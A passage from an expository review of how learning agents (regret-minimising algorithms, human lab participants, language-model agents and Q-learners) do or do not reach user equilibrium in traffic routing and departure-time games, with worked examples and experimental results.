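and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The learning rate or step size η describes how strongly one day's travel times change the probabilities. With a constant η and equal probabilities at the start, this is the logit formula applied to total past travel time, with η as the sensitivity.

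### Regret

Computer scientists have also asked what happens if drivers use different learning rules that are all good in one specific sense. A driver's regret after *T* days is

(1/*T*) [Σ *c*ₜ(*r*ₜ) − min Σ *c*ₜ(*r*)],

where *c*ₜ(*r*) is the travel time of route *r* on day *t*, *r*ₜ is the route the driver took, and the minimum is over all single routes. The abrupt drivers who all change roads every day average 25 minutes. The narrow road alternates between 10 and 30 minutes, so either road would have averaged 20, and the drivers' regret is five minutes.

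An algorithm is regret-minimising if its regret shrinks towards zero whatever the other drivers do. Hedge achieves this if its learning rate falls at a suitable pace. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) prove in *Routing Without Regret* that if all drivers use such algorithms, traffic is close to user equilibrium on most days. Specifically, for any tolerance ε, after enough days the average excess cost is at most ε on all but a fraction ε of the days so far. The proof assumes infinitely small drivers, who may use different algorithms and know nothing about each other's.

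The proof is short for the average traffic over all days if the link cost functions are linear.

1. With linear functions, each link's average travel time over the days equals its travel time at the average flow. The best single route in hindsight is therefore also the fastest route at the average flow.
2. If regret is at most ε, drivers' average travel time is at most ε above that of the best single route.
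3. More drivers are on a link on its slow days than on its fast days, so fluctuations in traffic can only add to drivers' average travel time. At the average flow it would be no higher, so the average excess cost there is also at most ε.

The third step also explains why most individual days must be close to equilibrium. Large swings in travel times would make drivers' average trip take clearly longer than the best fixed route, so their regret would not shrink.

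The theorem cannot cover every day, because learners sometimes try bad routes and many of them may do so at once. For standard algorithms, whose regret falls in proportion to 1/√*T*, halving ε also multiplies the number of days in the general bound by 256. This is only an upper limit, and traffic may reach approximate equilibrium much sooner.

The number of days also depends on how steeply travel times rise with traffic. Blum and colleagues give an example with two links. One has no delay until it carries a third of the drivers, and the other has none until it carries two thirds. Beyond those limits the delay jumps to 1. At equilibrium nobody is delayed, but learners keep overloading one link or the other. Each link is slow on about half the days, so always taking the same link would not have been much better, and regret is low. Yet every day at least a third of the drivers have a delay they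 could have avoided by taking the other link.

### Average traffic and daily traffic

Convergence can mean that average traffic over many days approaches equilibrium, or that each day's traffic does. The average can converge even if daily traffic never does. If all 1,000 drivers switch roads every day, the narrow road averages 500 drivers, which is the equilibrium number, but on any given day it has either 0 or 1,000.

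Krichene and colleagues prove that average traffic converges to equilibrium when learners minimise a form of regret that gives later days less weight. Daily traffic also converges, except on a set of days whose share of the total weight shrinks to zero. To rule out these exceptions, they need a narrower class of algorithms, which approach the replicator dynamics as their learning rates shrink.

Hedge belongs to this class if its learning rates fall towards zero, their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. The infinite sum lets drivers move as far as necessary from their starting probabilities, while the finite sum of squares limits the total effect of overshooting. A rate of 1/*t* on day *t* satisfies both conditions, but the bound on regret shrinks only like 1/log *T*. A rate of 1/*t*^0.6 also qualifies, and its bound shrinks faster. The theorem does not cover 1/√*t*, because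 the sum of its squares is infinite. Krichene and colleagues also assume that everyone learns the travel times of all routes each day, for example from an authority that publishes them. The theorem applies if drivers with the same origin and destination start with the same probabilities and use the same rule.

Shrinking learning rates do not guarantee that learners reach equilibrium in a reasonable time. In *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) study a family of algorithms that includes Hedge. They construct two-player games in which the number of rounds these algorithms need to get close to a Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of options, even with shrinking rates. These algorithms rely on totals of past results, so an option with a long good record can stay popular well after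 another has become better.

These are potential games, meaning that a single function, like *B* in traffic, tracks every player's gain from switching. Any such game is equivalent to a congestion game, but that congestion game need not resemble a road network in which travel times rise with traffic. The proof therefore doesn't show that commuters on ordinary roads would need so long.

### Learners who see only their own trips

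Most commuters know how long their own trip took, but not how long other routes would have taken, so they have to explore.

The theorem of Blum and colleagues still applies when learners observe only their own total travel time, because regret-minimising algorithms exist for that case. Learning is slower, however, and in the bound they cite for a general network, the number of days needed to bring regret below a given level grows with the cube of the number of links. *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (2016) proposes other regret-minimising algorithms whose convergence guarantees extend to learners with this limited feedback.

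The theory is less complete for a finite number of drivers, each of whom affects travel times. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) reports that Cohen and colleagues showed in 2017 that learners who see only their own results eventually reach a Nash equilibrium in almost all potential games, if they explore less and less. In 2024 Dadi and colleagues gave a bound for learners who see only their total travel time, but it limits the possible gain from switching averaged over the whole learning period, so learners could still be far from equilibrium on the last day.

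Michou and colleagues bound the expected gain from switching routes on every day, but their drivers get more information. Each driver learns the travel time on every link of the chosen route and how many others used it. The result assumes that all drivers share an origin and destination and know how many drivers there are, and that travel times strictly increase with traffic. Under these assumptions, the expected gain falls at least as fast as 1/*t*^(1/3) after *t* days, so halving the bound takes eight times as long. An earlier bound by Panageas and colleagues, for similar feedback, covers only the average over a learning period of *T* days. It falls like 1/*T*^(1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as long.

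Michou and colleagues' algorithm leads to the equilibrium in which every driver picks routes with the same probabilities. Simple learning rules tend to move away from such a state. If two drivers share two identical roads and each tosses a coin, the potential falls when one starts to favour the first road and the other the second. To prevent this, the algorithm adds a penalty for differing from the average driver, whose behaviour each driver estimates from the traffic on the links they used.

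The equilibrium they reach isn't the most efficient one. If there are two roads and each takes as many minutes as it has drivers, two drivers who choose by coin toss average 1.5 minutes, while two who always take different roads average 1 minute. With 1,000 drivers, the difference between coin tosses and an even split is only 0.1 per cent, so it matters mainly for experiments with a few agents.

### Cycles and chaos with a fixed step size

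Learning programs often use a fixed learning rate. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) show in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* that whether such a program reaches equilibrium can depend on the exact update formula. They compare two versions of multiplicative weights with the same parameter ε between 0 and 1. One multiplies the probability of a route with cost *c* by 1 − ε*c*, and the other multiplies it by (1 − ε)^*c*.

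The two factors are nearly equal for small ε but differ greatly for large ε. Suppose two drivers share two identical roads, each road costs half the number of drivers on it, and ε = 1 − e^(−10), which is almost 1. If both drivers take the first road with probability 0.6, its expected cost is 0.8 and the other road's is 0.7. The linear version multiplies the probabilities of taking the first and second roads by about 0.2 and 0.3, which brings both drivers almost exactly to the equilibrium of 0.5 the next day. With the exponential version, the probability of taking the first road falls to 0.36, then rises to 0.70, and eventually alternates between about 0.14 and 0.86.

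Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that, in every congestion game, the linear version lowers the expected potential at every step and reaches a Nash equilibrium from any start that gives every route some chance. Drivers may have different fixed learning rates, but 1 − ε*c* must stay positive for every possible cost, so higher travel times require a smaller ε. The exponential version has no such restriction and can overreact. If the two roads have different cost functions, it can become chaotic. Some pairs of starting points then lead to sequences that repeatedly come very close together and separate, without settling into a cycle.

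More traffic can cause the same instability even if drivers don't change how they learn. Suppose all drivers in the two-road example use Hedge with η = 0.3 per minute, and 600 take the narrow road on the first day.

| Drivers in total | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 452 | 524 | 488 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 381 | 649 | 328 | alternates between 805 and 195 |

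The narrow road has 500 drivers at equilibrium whether the total is 1,000 or 2,000. But if one per cent of all drivers move to it, its travel time rises by 12 seconds when the total is 1,000 and by 24 seconds when it is 2,000. With more drivers, the same shift in probabilities therefore produces a larger difference in travel time, which causes a larger shift back the next day.

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) analyse this mechanism in *The route to chaos in routing games*. They study a continuous stream of drivers on two roads whose travel times are proportional to their traffic. Let *b* be the share of drivers on the first road at equilibrium, and let *a* be the learning rate times the extra travel time, relative to the other road, that would result if all drivers moved to the first road from the second. The share *x* on the first road becomes

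*x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*) e^(*a*(*x* − *b*)))

the next day. Close to equilibrium, each day multiplies the deviation from *b* by 1 − *ab*(1 − *b*). If *a* exceeds 2/(*b*(1 − *b*)), this factor is below −1 and the deviation grows. The limit is 8 for an even split and about 9.5 if 70 per cent of drivers use one road at equilibrium.

Since *a* is proportional to the number of drivers, enough traffic makes their model unstable at any fixed learning rate. With an even split, drivers end up in a two-day cycle. With an uneven split, two-day cycles give way to longer ones as traffic grows, and eventually to chaos. Chotibut and colleagues extend the results to more routes, polynomial cost functions and drivers with different learning rates.

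The conclusion depends on how equilibrium shares change with traffic. The shares stay the same in their model, but in the two-road example the narrow road's share shrinks as traffic grows. With η = 0.3, the equilibrium becomes unstable above 1,500 drivers, but with η below 0.2 it stays stable against small disturbances at any volume.

Chotibut and colleagues prove that the average of daily traffic over time is exactly the equilibrium, even when the traffic cycles or behaves chaotically. This is because each day lowers the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*) by *a*(*x* − *b*). The logarithm stays within fixed limits in the long run, so the deviations of *x* from *b* average to zero.

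Of the 2,000 drivers, the number on the narrow road alternates between 805 and 195. The average is 500, so a relative gap calculated from average traffic would be zero. On individual days the gap is 11 or 28 per cent, and the mean trip takes 20.9 minutes instead of 20. The loss can be much larger in the model of Chotibut and colleagues with two identical roads, where equilibrium is also the system optimum. With enough traffic, nearly everyone takes the same road on any given day, and the average trip takes almost twice as long as at equilibrium.

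This doesn't contradict the theorem about regret, because regret need not vanish with a fixed learning rate. In the model of Chotibut and colleagues, regret is proportional to the variance of daily traffic around equilibrium. Shrinking the learning rate over time eventually ends the instability, but this can take very long with many drivers and may never happen if the number of drivers keeps growing. A study of learning agents should therefore report the relative gap on individual days, alongside any average.

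*Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) adds memory loss to the same kind of model and finds that it can prevent chaos. But drivers who react too strongly still destabilise traffic, and when traffic does settle, it settles at a slightly different equilibrium, as in Horowitz's model.

### Adjusting departure times

Choosing when to leave is harder to learn than choosing a route, even with small steps. Takamasa Iryo showed in 2008 that the equilibrium at a single bottleneck can be unstable when commuters gradually move to departure times with lower costs. In 2019 Iryo proved that departure-time choice is unstable under the replicator dynamics, which do converge for route choice.

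Vickrey's bottleneck with 900 commuters shows how day-to-day adjustment goes wrong. At equilibrium everyone's cost equals 18 minutes of waiting. If 20 commuters who would have left at 8:33 leave at 8:30 instead, everyone who leaves between those times faces a queue 20 vehicles longer and waits one minute more. They also arrive one minute less early, which offsets half a minute of the extra wait, so their cost rises to 18.5 minutes. The 20 who moved average only 18.25, because those at the front of the group have few of the others ahead of them.

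The commuters who left after the extra departures therefore have the strongest reason to change, although their own number is normal. When they move, they create new peaks and gaps elsewhere instead of removing the original peak. On parallel roads, by contrast, the drivers who gain by switching are those on the overcrowded road. Departure-time choice also has no counterpart to *B*, because commuters who leave earlier delay those behind them, but later commuters don't delay those ahead.

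Stable rules do exist. In 2020 Wen-Long Jin described one in which commuters first choose when to arrive, moving towards arrival times with smaller penalties for being early or late. They then set their departure times so that total costs balance out. Jin proved that the usual equilibrium is stable under this rule. The rule requires commuters to plan backwards from their arrival, so the proof doesn't carry over to agents that favour departure times that have worked well. If such agents fail to settle, the cause may be the bottleneck problem and not a fault in their training.

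### Drivers who remember only a few routes

Most of these models assume that drivers keep every route in mind. *Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (Alqithami, 2026) studies drivers who remember only a limited number of routes, though a navigation service may show them others. They choose among these routes by a logit rule, and their choices determine what they remember the next day. Alqithami proves that, under mild conditions, there is a "Forgetful Wardrop Equilibrium", in which both traffic and the distribution of memories stay the same from day to day.

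If drivers remember only their last route, the result is a stochastic user equilibrium in which each route has an extra weight proportional to how often the service shows it. This equilibrium is unique because it minimises *B* plus a term that depends on the weights. For drivers who remember more routes, Alqithami gives an approximation but no general bound on its error.

The average trip can get shorter when some drivers forget a route. If 750 of the 1,000 drivers in the two-road example don't remember the narrow road, the other 250 take it and traffic is at the system optimum. If the 750 then remember it, some of them switch until 500 drivers use it, and the mean trip rises from 18.75 to 20 minutes. Alqithami calls this a "Recall Braess Paradox" and proves that on every network with at least two routes between an origin and a destination, some cost functions produce it.

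Traffic also need not settle at an equilibrium of this kind. In Alqithami's simulations, traffic in some populations oscillates instead of settling at the predicted state. The simulations use no data on what real travellers remember.

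## Do people and language-model agents settle at the equilibrium?

The learning rules in the previous section respond to travel times by a fixed formula. People do not, and neither do agents built on large language models, which read a description of the commute and reply with a route. Only experiments can show whether people and these agents reach user equilibrium.

### People in the laboratory

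In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) ran twelve sessions of 18 participants, mostly students, who each chose between two roads 200 times. The main road took 6 + 2*n* minutes with *n* drivers on it, and the side road took 12 + 3*n*. In each round, participants earned 40 points minus their travel time, and the experimenters later exchanged the points for money. At equilibrium, 12 drivers take the main road and six the side road, and every trip takes 30 minutes.

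Average traffic was almost exactly at the equilibrium of six drivers on the side road. The side road averaged 5.98 drivers in the six sessions where participants learned only their own travel time after each round, and 6.06 in the six where they learned the times on both roads. No session average differed from six by more than 0.17. Total travel time is lowest with seven drivers on the side road, so the averages fit Wardrop's first principle better than his second, although total travel time differs by only one minute in 540 between the two states.

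Traffic never settled from round to round. The number of drivers on the side road had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.9 in every session, so a round with eight drivers there was not unusual. In such a round, the side road took 36 minutes and the main road 26, and any one of the eight could have saved eight minutes by switching. The relative gap was 14.6 per cent.

These swings add little to total travel time. With 6 + *d* drivers on the side road, total travel time is 540 − 6*d* + 5*d*² minutes, so swings of the observed size lengthen the average trip by about 0.8 minutes, or less than 3 per cent.

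About a quarter of the participants changed roads from one round to the next, slightly fewer when they knew both travel times. Those who changed more often tended to earn less. Players who randomised as game theory predicts, each choosing the main road with the same equilibrium probability of 0.68, would have changed roads 72 per cent more often than Selten and colleagues observed.

Participants also reacted to the same experience in opposite ways. Selten and colleagues classed 44 per cent as direct responders, who tended to change roads after a slow trip. Another 14 per cent were contrary responders, who tended to change after a fast trip, perhaps because they expected others to crowd onto the road that had just been fast. The rest showed no clear pattern, and four people never changed roads. When some drivers leave a slow road and others stay because they expect it to empty, fewer move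 at once, which may help keep average traffic near equilibrium.

Equilibrium and optimum nearly coincide on these two roads, so Braess's network is a sharper test. *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) tested the paradox on two networks. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) later repeated one of these tests with language models and describes the original design. Eighteen people played 40 rounds on the network without the shortcut and 40 with it. Each of the two original routes has one link that costs each driver 10 points for every driver using it and one that always costs 210. Participants received 400 points a round and kept what they did not spend on travel.

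| | Upper route | Lower route | Shortcut | Cost per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium without the shortcut | 9 | 9 | – | 300 |
| People without the shortcut | 9.02 | 8.98 | – | |
| Equilibrium with the shortcut | 0 | 0 | 18 | 360 |
| People with the shortcut | 1.72 | 1.47 | 14.82 | |

Total cost on the larger network is lowest when only two to four drivers use the shortcut, which averages about 298 points per driver. Nearly all participants used it, as the first principle predicts, even though at equilibrium the shortcut reduces each driver's earnings from 100 points a round to 40. Rapoport and colleagues conclude that experience strengthens the paradox. Gisches and Rapoport found that average route choices approach equilibrium both when participants see everyone's choices and payoffs and when they see only their own payoff.

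The larger network is easy to learn, however. A link that costs 10 points for each driver on it never costs more than 180, so the shortcut route always costs at least 30 points less than either of the others, and participants did not have to predict what anyone else would do. On Selten's roads, the better choice depended on what the other 17 people did, and participants kept switching routes for all 200 rounds.

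### Commuters on real roads

Real commuters have many more routes to choose from and do not know the travel times on most of them. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, tested the first principle with GPS records of routes taken by residents of Minneapolis–St. Paul. Tang, Levinson and Cheng report that in their earlier research, fewer than 40 per cent of commuters took the shortest path, but 90 per cent took a route within five minutes of it. Most travellers in the later study also took longer paths, depending partly on the length of the trip, the number of turns and the driver's age. Tang and colleagues write that the simplest explanation is that people care about more than average travel time.

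An older survey described in *How far is traffic from user equilibrium?* gives a similar figure. Of 188 people who reported their usual route, 37 per cent took the fastest route, counting two routes as the same if they overlapped by 90 per cent. But the travel times came from a traffic model, so some of the others may have known a route that was faster in practice than the model's fastest route.

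The share of drivers on the fastest route is also a poor measure of distance from equilibrium. If 501 of the 1,000 drivers in the two-road example choose the narrow road, their trip takes 20.02 minutes, while the wide road takes 20. Half the drivers are then on the slower route, but the relative gap is only 0.05 per cent. The finding that most commuters are within five minutes of the fastest route is more informative, but five minutes is a fifth of a 25-minute trip. Field tests should therefore report both how many drivers lose time and how much time they lose.

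Monnot, Benita and Piliouras estimated the price of anarchy in their Singapore study, but a low ratio does not show that traffic is at equilibrium. With 400 drivers on the narrow road, total travel time is only about 2 per cent above the optimum, yet 600 drivers could each save almost two minutes by switching.

### Equilibrium with a tolerance

Transport researchers have responded to such findings by relaxing the first principle. In a boundedly rational user equilibrium, drivers do not bother to switch unless they would save more than some tolerance ε. If route *r* carries traffic and *q* is any other route between the same points, then

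*c*(*r*) ≤ *c*(*q*) + ε.

With ε = 0, this is user equilibrium. *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (Liu, Yang and Yin, 2025) gives the usual reason for allowing ε > 0: travellers have habits and do not always make strategic decisions.

The tolerance turns a single prediction into a range. With ε = 2 minutes, any number from 400 to 600 drivers on the narrow road is an equilibrium, and the mean trip takes between 19.2 and 21.2 minutes. With ε = 5 minutes, the range widens to 250 to 750 drivers, which includes both the system optimum, where the mean trip takes 18.75 minutes, and a state where it takes 23.75 minutes. If drivers accept routes up to five minutes slower than the fastest, a researcher cannot tell from their choices alone whether traffic is efficient.

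Traffic may also depend on its history. Suppose 600 drivers use the narrow road, ε is two minutes, and the road then closes for repairs. When it reopens, drivers switch back only while doing so saves them more than two minutes, so the number using the road levels off at about 400. A model with a single equilibrium would predict a return to 600.

A tolerance can explain why people stay on slower routes, but not why a quarter of Selten's participants kept changing roads. Researchers also have to set the tolerance, ε, from separate evidence, such as how people respond to a new road. If they choose it after seeing the traffic, they can make almost any result count as an equilibrium.

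### Fifty agents and a traffic warning

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 language-model agents commuted on two identical roads. A road carrying *n* of the *N* drivers takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes. An even split is both the user equilibrium and the system optimum, and every trip then takes 60 minutes.

Each agent was a separate request to GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with its optional step-by-step reasoning switched off. The prompt contained the rules, the agent's own routes and travel times for the past five days, any traffic message, and an instruction to think about how other drivers might react to the same information. One group received no traffic message, one received yesterday's times on both roads, and one received a tip naming the road that had been less crowded. The last group received the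 tip and a warning that many drivers "are expected to see this same information and switch". Each group played 60 rounds in ten separate runs.

| Daily message | Agents on the busier road, of 50 | Agents changing roads each day | Mean minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 99% | 96 |
| Yesterday's times | 37 | 66% | 71 |
| Tip | 32 | 71% | 64 |
| Tip and warning | 48 | 7% | 95 |

In all ten pairs of runs, the warning added about 30 minutes to the average trip. Nearly all the agents who read it avoided the recommended road, so that road stayed almost empty and the next day's message recommended it again. About 96 per cent of the agents were on the same road day after day. Ezaki and colleagues continued the ten runs to round 100, and the pattern persisted in all of them.

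This state is stable but not an equilibrium. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent who switched would be the fourth driver on the other road and would need 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes. The relative gap is about 73 per cent.

The weaker kinds of equilibrium do not fit the results either. In the logit model, the faster of two roads always attracts at least half of the drivers. A boundedly rational equilibrium would fit only if drivers were willing to forgo time savings of up to 69 minutes, which is longer than the whole trip when drivers split evenly between the roads.

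The agents also had the chance to learn from experience. In runs with 20 agents and the same warning, those who had a slow trip changed roads the next day only 3 per cent of the time. The few who tried the empty road had a fast trip, but then always went back to the crowded one. In a sample of the one-sentence reasons agents gave for their choices, 89 per cent mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. This fits the explanation that the agents expected others to follow the tip, though the reasons they gave may not be what determined their choices.

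Without any message, the average trip was just as long, but here because nearly all agents switched together each morning from the crowded road to the other one, like the abrupt drivers in the previous section. Over many days, each road still averaged about 25 agents, the equilibrium number.

### Changing who gets the message

Ezaki and colleagues also changed the message halfway through some runs. When yesterday's times replaced the tip and warning, at least 96 per cent of agents chose the emptier road the next morning, so the jam moved there. The swings then shrank, and the average trip fell to between 67 and 74 minutes. When the warning replaced yesterday's times, no agent took the recommended road the next day. The agents were therefore responding mainly to the current message and had not become attached to one road.

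Warning some of the agents, but not all, shortened the average trip. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when everyone received yesterday's times, 65 when five agents received the tip and warning instead, and 95 when all 20 did. About 70 per cent of agents who see yesterday's times choose the emptier road, compared with about 4 per cent of those who see the warning. If neither group changed its behaviour, warning 30 per cent of agents would therefore put about half of all agents on each road. The real mixed groups still fluctuated more than this calculation predicts.

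The same information can also have opposite effects on different learners. Ezaki and colleagues simulated drivers who learn by a logit rule, and giving them the previous day's travel times lengthened their average trip from 61 minutes to 91. The same information shortened the language-model agents' average trip from 96 minutes to 71.

### People with the same warning

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people online, who played 40 rounds in twelve groups of 20. The average trip took 62.0 minutes in the six groups that saw yesterday's times and 61.8 minutes in the six that saw the tip and warning. GPT agents in groups of the same size took 73 minutes with yesterday's times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

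On identical roads, such a result is weak evidence that people respond well to travel times, because 20 people who tossed coins would also average 62.0 minutes. But some participants consistently took the road that had been less crowded, others consistently avoided it, and most kept their habits from the first half of the session to the second, so they were not choosing at random. These opposite habits balanced out across the group, as in Selten's experiment. Under the warning, 38 people said they usually took the faster-looking road, and 47 said they took the other because they expected people to switch.

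The comparison with agents is inexact. Unlike the people, the agents were told to anticipate other drivers. People also earned a bonus for short trips.

In a further experiment, 240 other people played in groups of 20 that included five, ten or 15 GPT agents, with eight groups of each kind. Everyone saw the tip and warning. The participants knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many.

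| Agents | People | People on the recommended road | Mean minutes, people | Mean minutes, agents | Mean minutes, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 65% | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 83% | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 5 | 91% | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and people learned to use it. With ten agents, people could almost restore the balance by taking the road the agents left empty. With 15 agents, there were too few people to do this. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, trips take 80 minutes on the agents' road and 40 on the people's, which is close to what happened. The people were then making their best choice given what the agents did, but any one agent could have cut its trip to 44 minutes by switching roads.

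People did not need to know how many agents there were. Asked at the end, they estimated the share of AI players at 63, 67 and 69 per cent on average, when it was 25, 50 and 75 per cent respectively. They responded to their own trips, changing roads 73 per cent of the time after a slow day and 22 per cent after a fast one, compared with 47 and 43 per cent in the all-human groups with the same warning.

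Traffic was less balanced with 15 agents than with five in all eight comparisons. The formal test treats these comparisons as independent, although several used participants recruited at the same time. Groups that needed more people also started first, so the results may partly reflect differences between participants who arrived early and late. Still, traffic was less balanced in every group with 15 agents than in any group with fewer.

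### Other models and more reasoning

The warning had a smaller effect on most other models, as the means over five runs with 50 agents show.

| Model | Minutes with tip | Minutes with tip and warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 |
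| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92.4 | 89.5 |

Ezaki and colleagues call a run frozen if it is very unbalanced, at most 20 per cent of agents change roads each day, and the same road stays busier for at least ten rounds. No run with Claude or Gemini met all three conditions, though three Claude runs met the other two and only slightly exceeded the 20 per cent limit. The warning had a smaller effect on these models because they already avoided the recommended road when they saw only the tip, so the smaller effect does not show that they shared the roads well.

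Reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini escape the frozen state but had the opposite effect on the newer GPT-6 Luna. At its default setting of medium reasoning, Luna froze in all ten runs, with or without the warning. Its agents apparently worked out for themselves that others might follow the tip. Acting on that thought makes sense for one driver when the many others think differently, but it fails when every driver does the same.

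Small changes in wording also affected travel times. With GPT-5.4-mini, one paraphrase of the warning again produced 95-minute trips, while another produced 83-minute trips. A result from one model and one prompt is therefore poor evidence of how language models in general choose routes.

### How agents see their own history

A language model has no memory of earlier rounds unless the prompt supplies one. Goodyear and colleagues had 18 GPT-4o agents choose routes on Rapoport's two networks and tested eight ways of supplying that memory. The agents saw either the full transcript of earlier exchanges or a short summary, either their payoffs or their regret (here, the points they would have gained by taking the best route in that round), and either everyone's choices or only their own.

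At equilibrium, all 18 agents on the network with the shortcut use it. When the language-model agents saw full transcripts, payoffs and everyone's choices, only 4.7 used it on average. When they saw summaries, regret and only their own choices, 17.7 did, which is closer to equilibrium than the 14.8 among Rapoport's participants. With Hedge, the learning algorithm from the previous section, 13.9 used it.

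However, these agents saw a list of past regrets, which made the best route easy to identify. The shortcut is always the best route, so its regret is always zero, while any other route has a regret of at least 30 points. Behaviour close to equilibrium in this format shows that the agents can use such a list, but not that they would find the best route from travel times alone.

On the network without the shortcut, average flows were close to nine on each route in most formats. But with full transcripts, only about 15 per cent of agents were on the emptier route in a typical round, compared with about 40 per cent with summaries and 50 per cent at equilibrium. Most agents were switching back and forth together, so the uneven flows in individual rounds averaged out.

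### Agents that settled

Liu and colleagues report that language-model agents reached user equilibrium in one case. Forty agents chose between two routes that take 20 + 3*n* and 40 + *n* minutes, where *n* is the number of drivers on the route. On the first day, all 40 took the first route, which looked faster, and the trip took 140 minutes. After six days of adjustment, 15 were on the first route and 25 on the second, and both routes took 65 minutes. The agents kept to these routes for the rest of the 20 days.

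The prompts were designed to make agents settle. They gave each agent some reluctance to change and included a reminder that others were adjusting too. In a related test where agents chose when to leave home, Liu and colleagues removed these instructions one at a time. Without the reminder about others, agents left earlier and earlier to avoid the queue. Without the reluctance to change, they settled more slowly or not at all.

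The departure-time test shows that a close match to equilibrium can mislead. Forty agents were due at work at 9:00, after a 30-minute drive and then a bottleneck that let one vehicle through per minute. A minute in traffic counted as much as three minutes of arriving early, and a minute of lateness counted as much as ten. At equilibrium, arrivals would be spread evenly from 8:24 to 9:04. After 40 days, they were spread almost evenly from 8:30 to 9:07, which Liu and colleagues consider very close.

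Any queue at this bottleneck produces one arrival per minute, so departure times are better evidence of whether the agents reached equilibrium. In the last ten days, 97 per cent of agents left between 8:00 and 8:15, whereas only a little over half would at equilibrium. If 39 agents leave within those 15 minutes, the last waits about 23 minutes and arrives about eight minutes late, which costs as much as arriving 149 minutes early. The first does not wait and arrives only 30 minutes early. At equilibrium, both would have the same cost, about 36. The agents had settled into a stable pattern, but many could have done much better by leaving before 8:00.

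Sun and Li give the language model a smaller role. Each agent represents all travellers between two points and keeps a probability for each of their routes. Each day the model, DeepSeek-V3.1, receives the travel times and picks routes to use more often. A fixed formula then raises the probabilities of those routes, by smaller amounts as the days pass. On three test networks, including Sioux Falls, the relative gap fell close to zero within about ten days and stayed there.

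When the model set the new probabilities itself, traffic kept oscillating for all 50 days in every case except one version on Sioux Falls, which settled at a gap of about 2 per cent. The method of successive averages, which uses the same shrinking steps as the guided version, did about as well. The guided version's stability therefore seems to come more from the formula than from the model's judgement.

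The model's judgement matters more when routes differ in more than time. In one of Sun and Li's tests, travellers chose between a free road and a faster toll road, and 55 per cent paid the toll. Sun and Li then added a second toll road that was slower and more expensive than the first. Almost nobody used it, but the share on the first toll road rose to 66 per cent. A user equilibrium in which drivers weigh tolls against time at a fixed rate predicts no change. Shoppers show a similar decoy effect when an inferior product makes another look better, but Sun and Li caution that field data are needed to show whether drivers do the same.

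## What do reinforcement learning agents learn in small routing games?

The simplest reinforcement learning agents start a routing game with no expectations about other drivers, unlike language models. They keep one number for each route and update it after a trip. In games small enough to solve by hand, some groups of these agents settle close to user equilibrium, some swing back and forth for as long as they keep learning, and some get stuck at a different outcome.

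### One driver's estimates

Most of these studies use Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*a*) of the reward from each action *a*. Here *a* is a route and the reward *r* is the negative of the travel time. After each trip, the agent changes the estimate for the route it took to

*Q*(*a*) + α(*r* − *Q*(*a*)).

The learning rate α determines how far one trip moves the estimate. At α = 1 the estimate depends only on the latest trip on the route, and at α = 0.01 it reflects roughly the last 100. Researchers call this version stateless because the agent receives no information, such as a traffic report, before it chooses. Under the usual epsilon-greedy rule, the agent picks a route at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the route with the best estimate.

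Suppose a driver in the two-road example has α = 0.5 and at first expects 15 minutes on the narrow road and 20 on the wide one. The table gives the estimates in minutes, so lower is better.

| Day | Road taken | Narrow road's actual time | Estimate for narrow road afterwards | Estimate for wide road afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow | 22.0 | 18.5 | 20 |
| 2 | Narrow | 21.2 | 19.9 | 20 |
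| 3 | Narrow | 20.8 | 20.3 | 20 |
| 4 | Wide | 18.0 | 20.3 | 20 |
| 5 | Wide | 18.0 | 20.3 | 20 |
| 6 | Narrow, at random | 18.0 | 19.2 | 20 |

On day 4 many other drivers have left the narrow road, and it is two minutes faster than the wide one. The driver doesn't find out, because the estimate for a route changes only when the driver takes it. The random choice on day 6 corrects the error. With ε = 0.01, the driver would randomly take the narrow road only about once in 200 days. Horowitz's drivers average travel times in the same way, but they update every route every day.

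Ramos, da Silva and Bazzan (2017), in *Learning to Minimise Regret in Route Choice*, state that a single Q-learner finds the best action if it tries every action infinitely often and its learning and exploration rates fall to zero. This result assumes rewards come from a fixed source. But in independent learning, each driver treats the others as part of its environment, which keeps changing as they revise their choices.

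### Learners that estimate their own regret

Ramos and colleagues proposed an algorithm to bring such drivers to user equilibrium. Each driver learns from regret instead of travel time. True regret depends on the travel times of all routes, which the driver doesn't know. The algorithm therefore assumes that a route still takes as long as it did when the driver last used it. If the driver has never used a route, the algorithm uses the travel time of the empty route.

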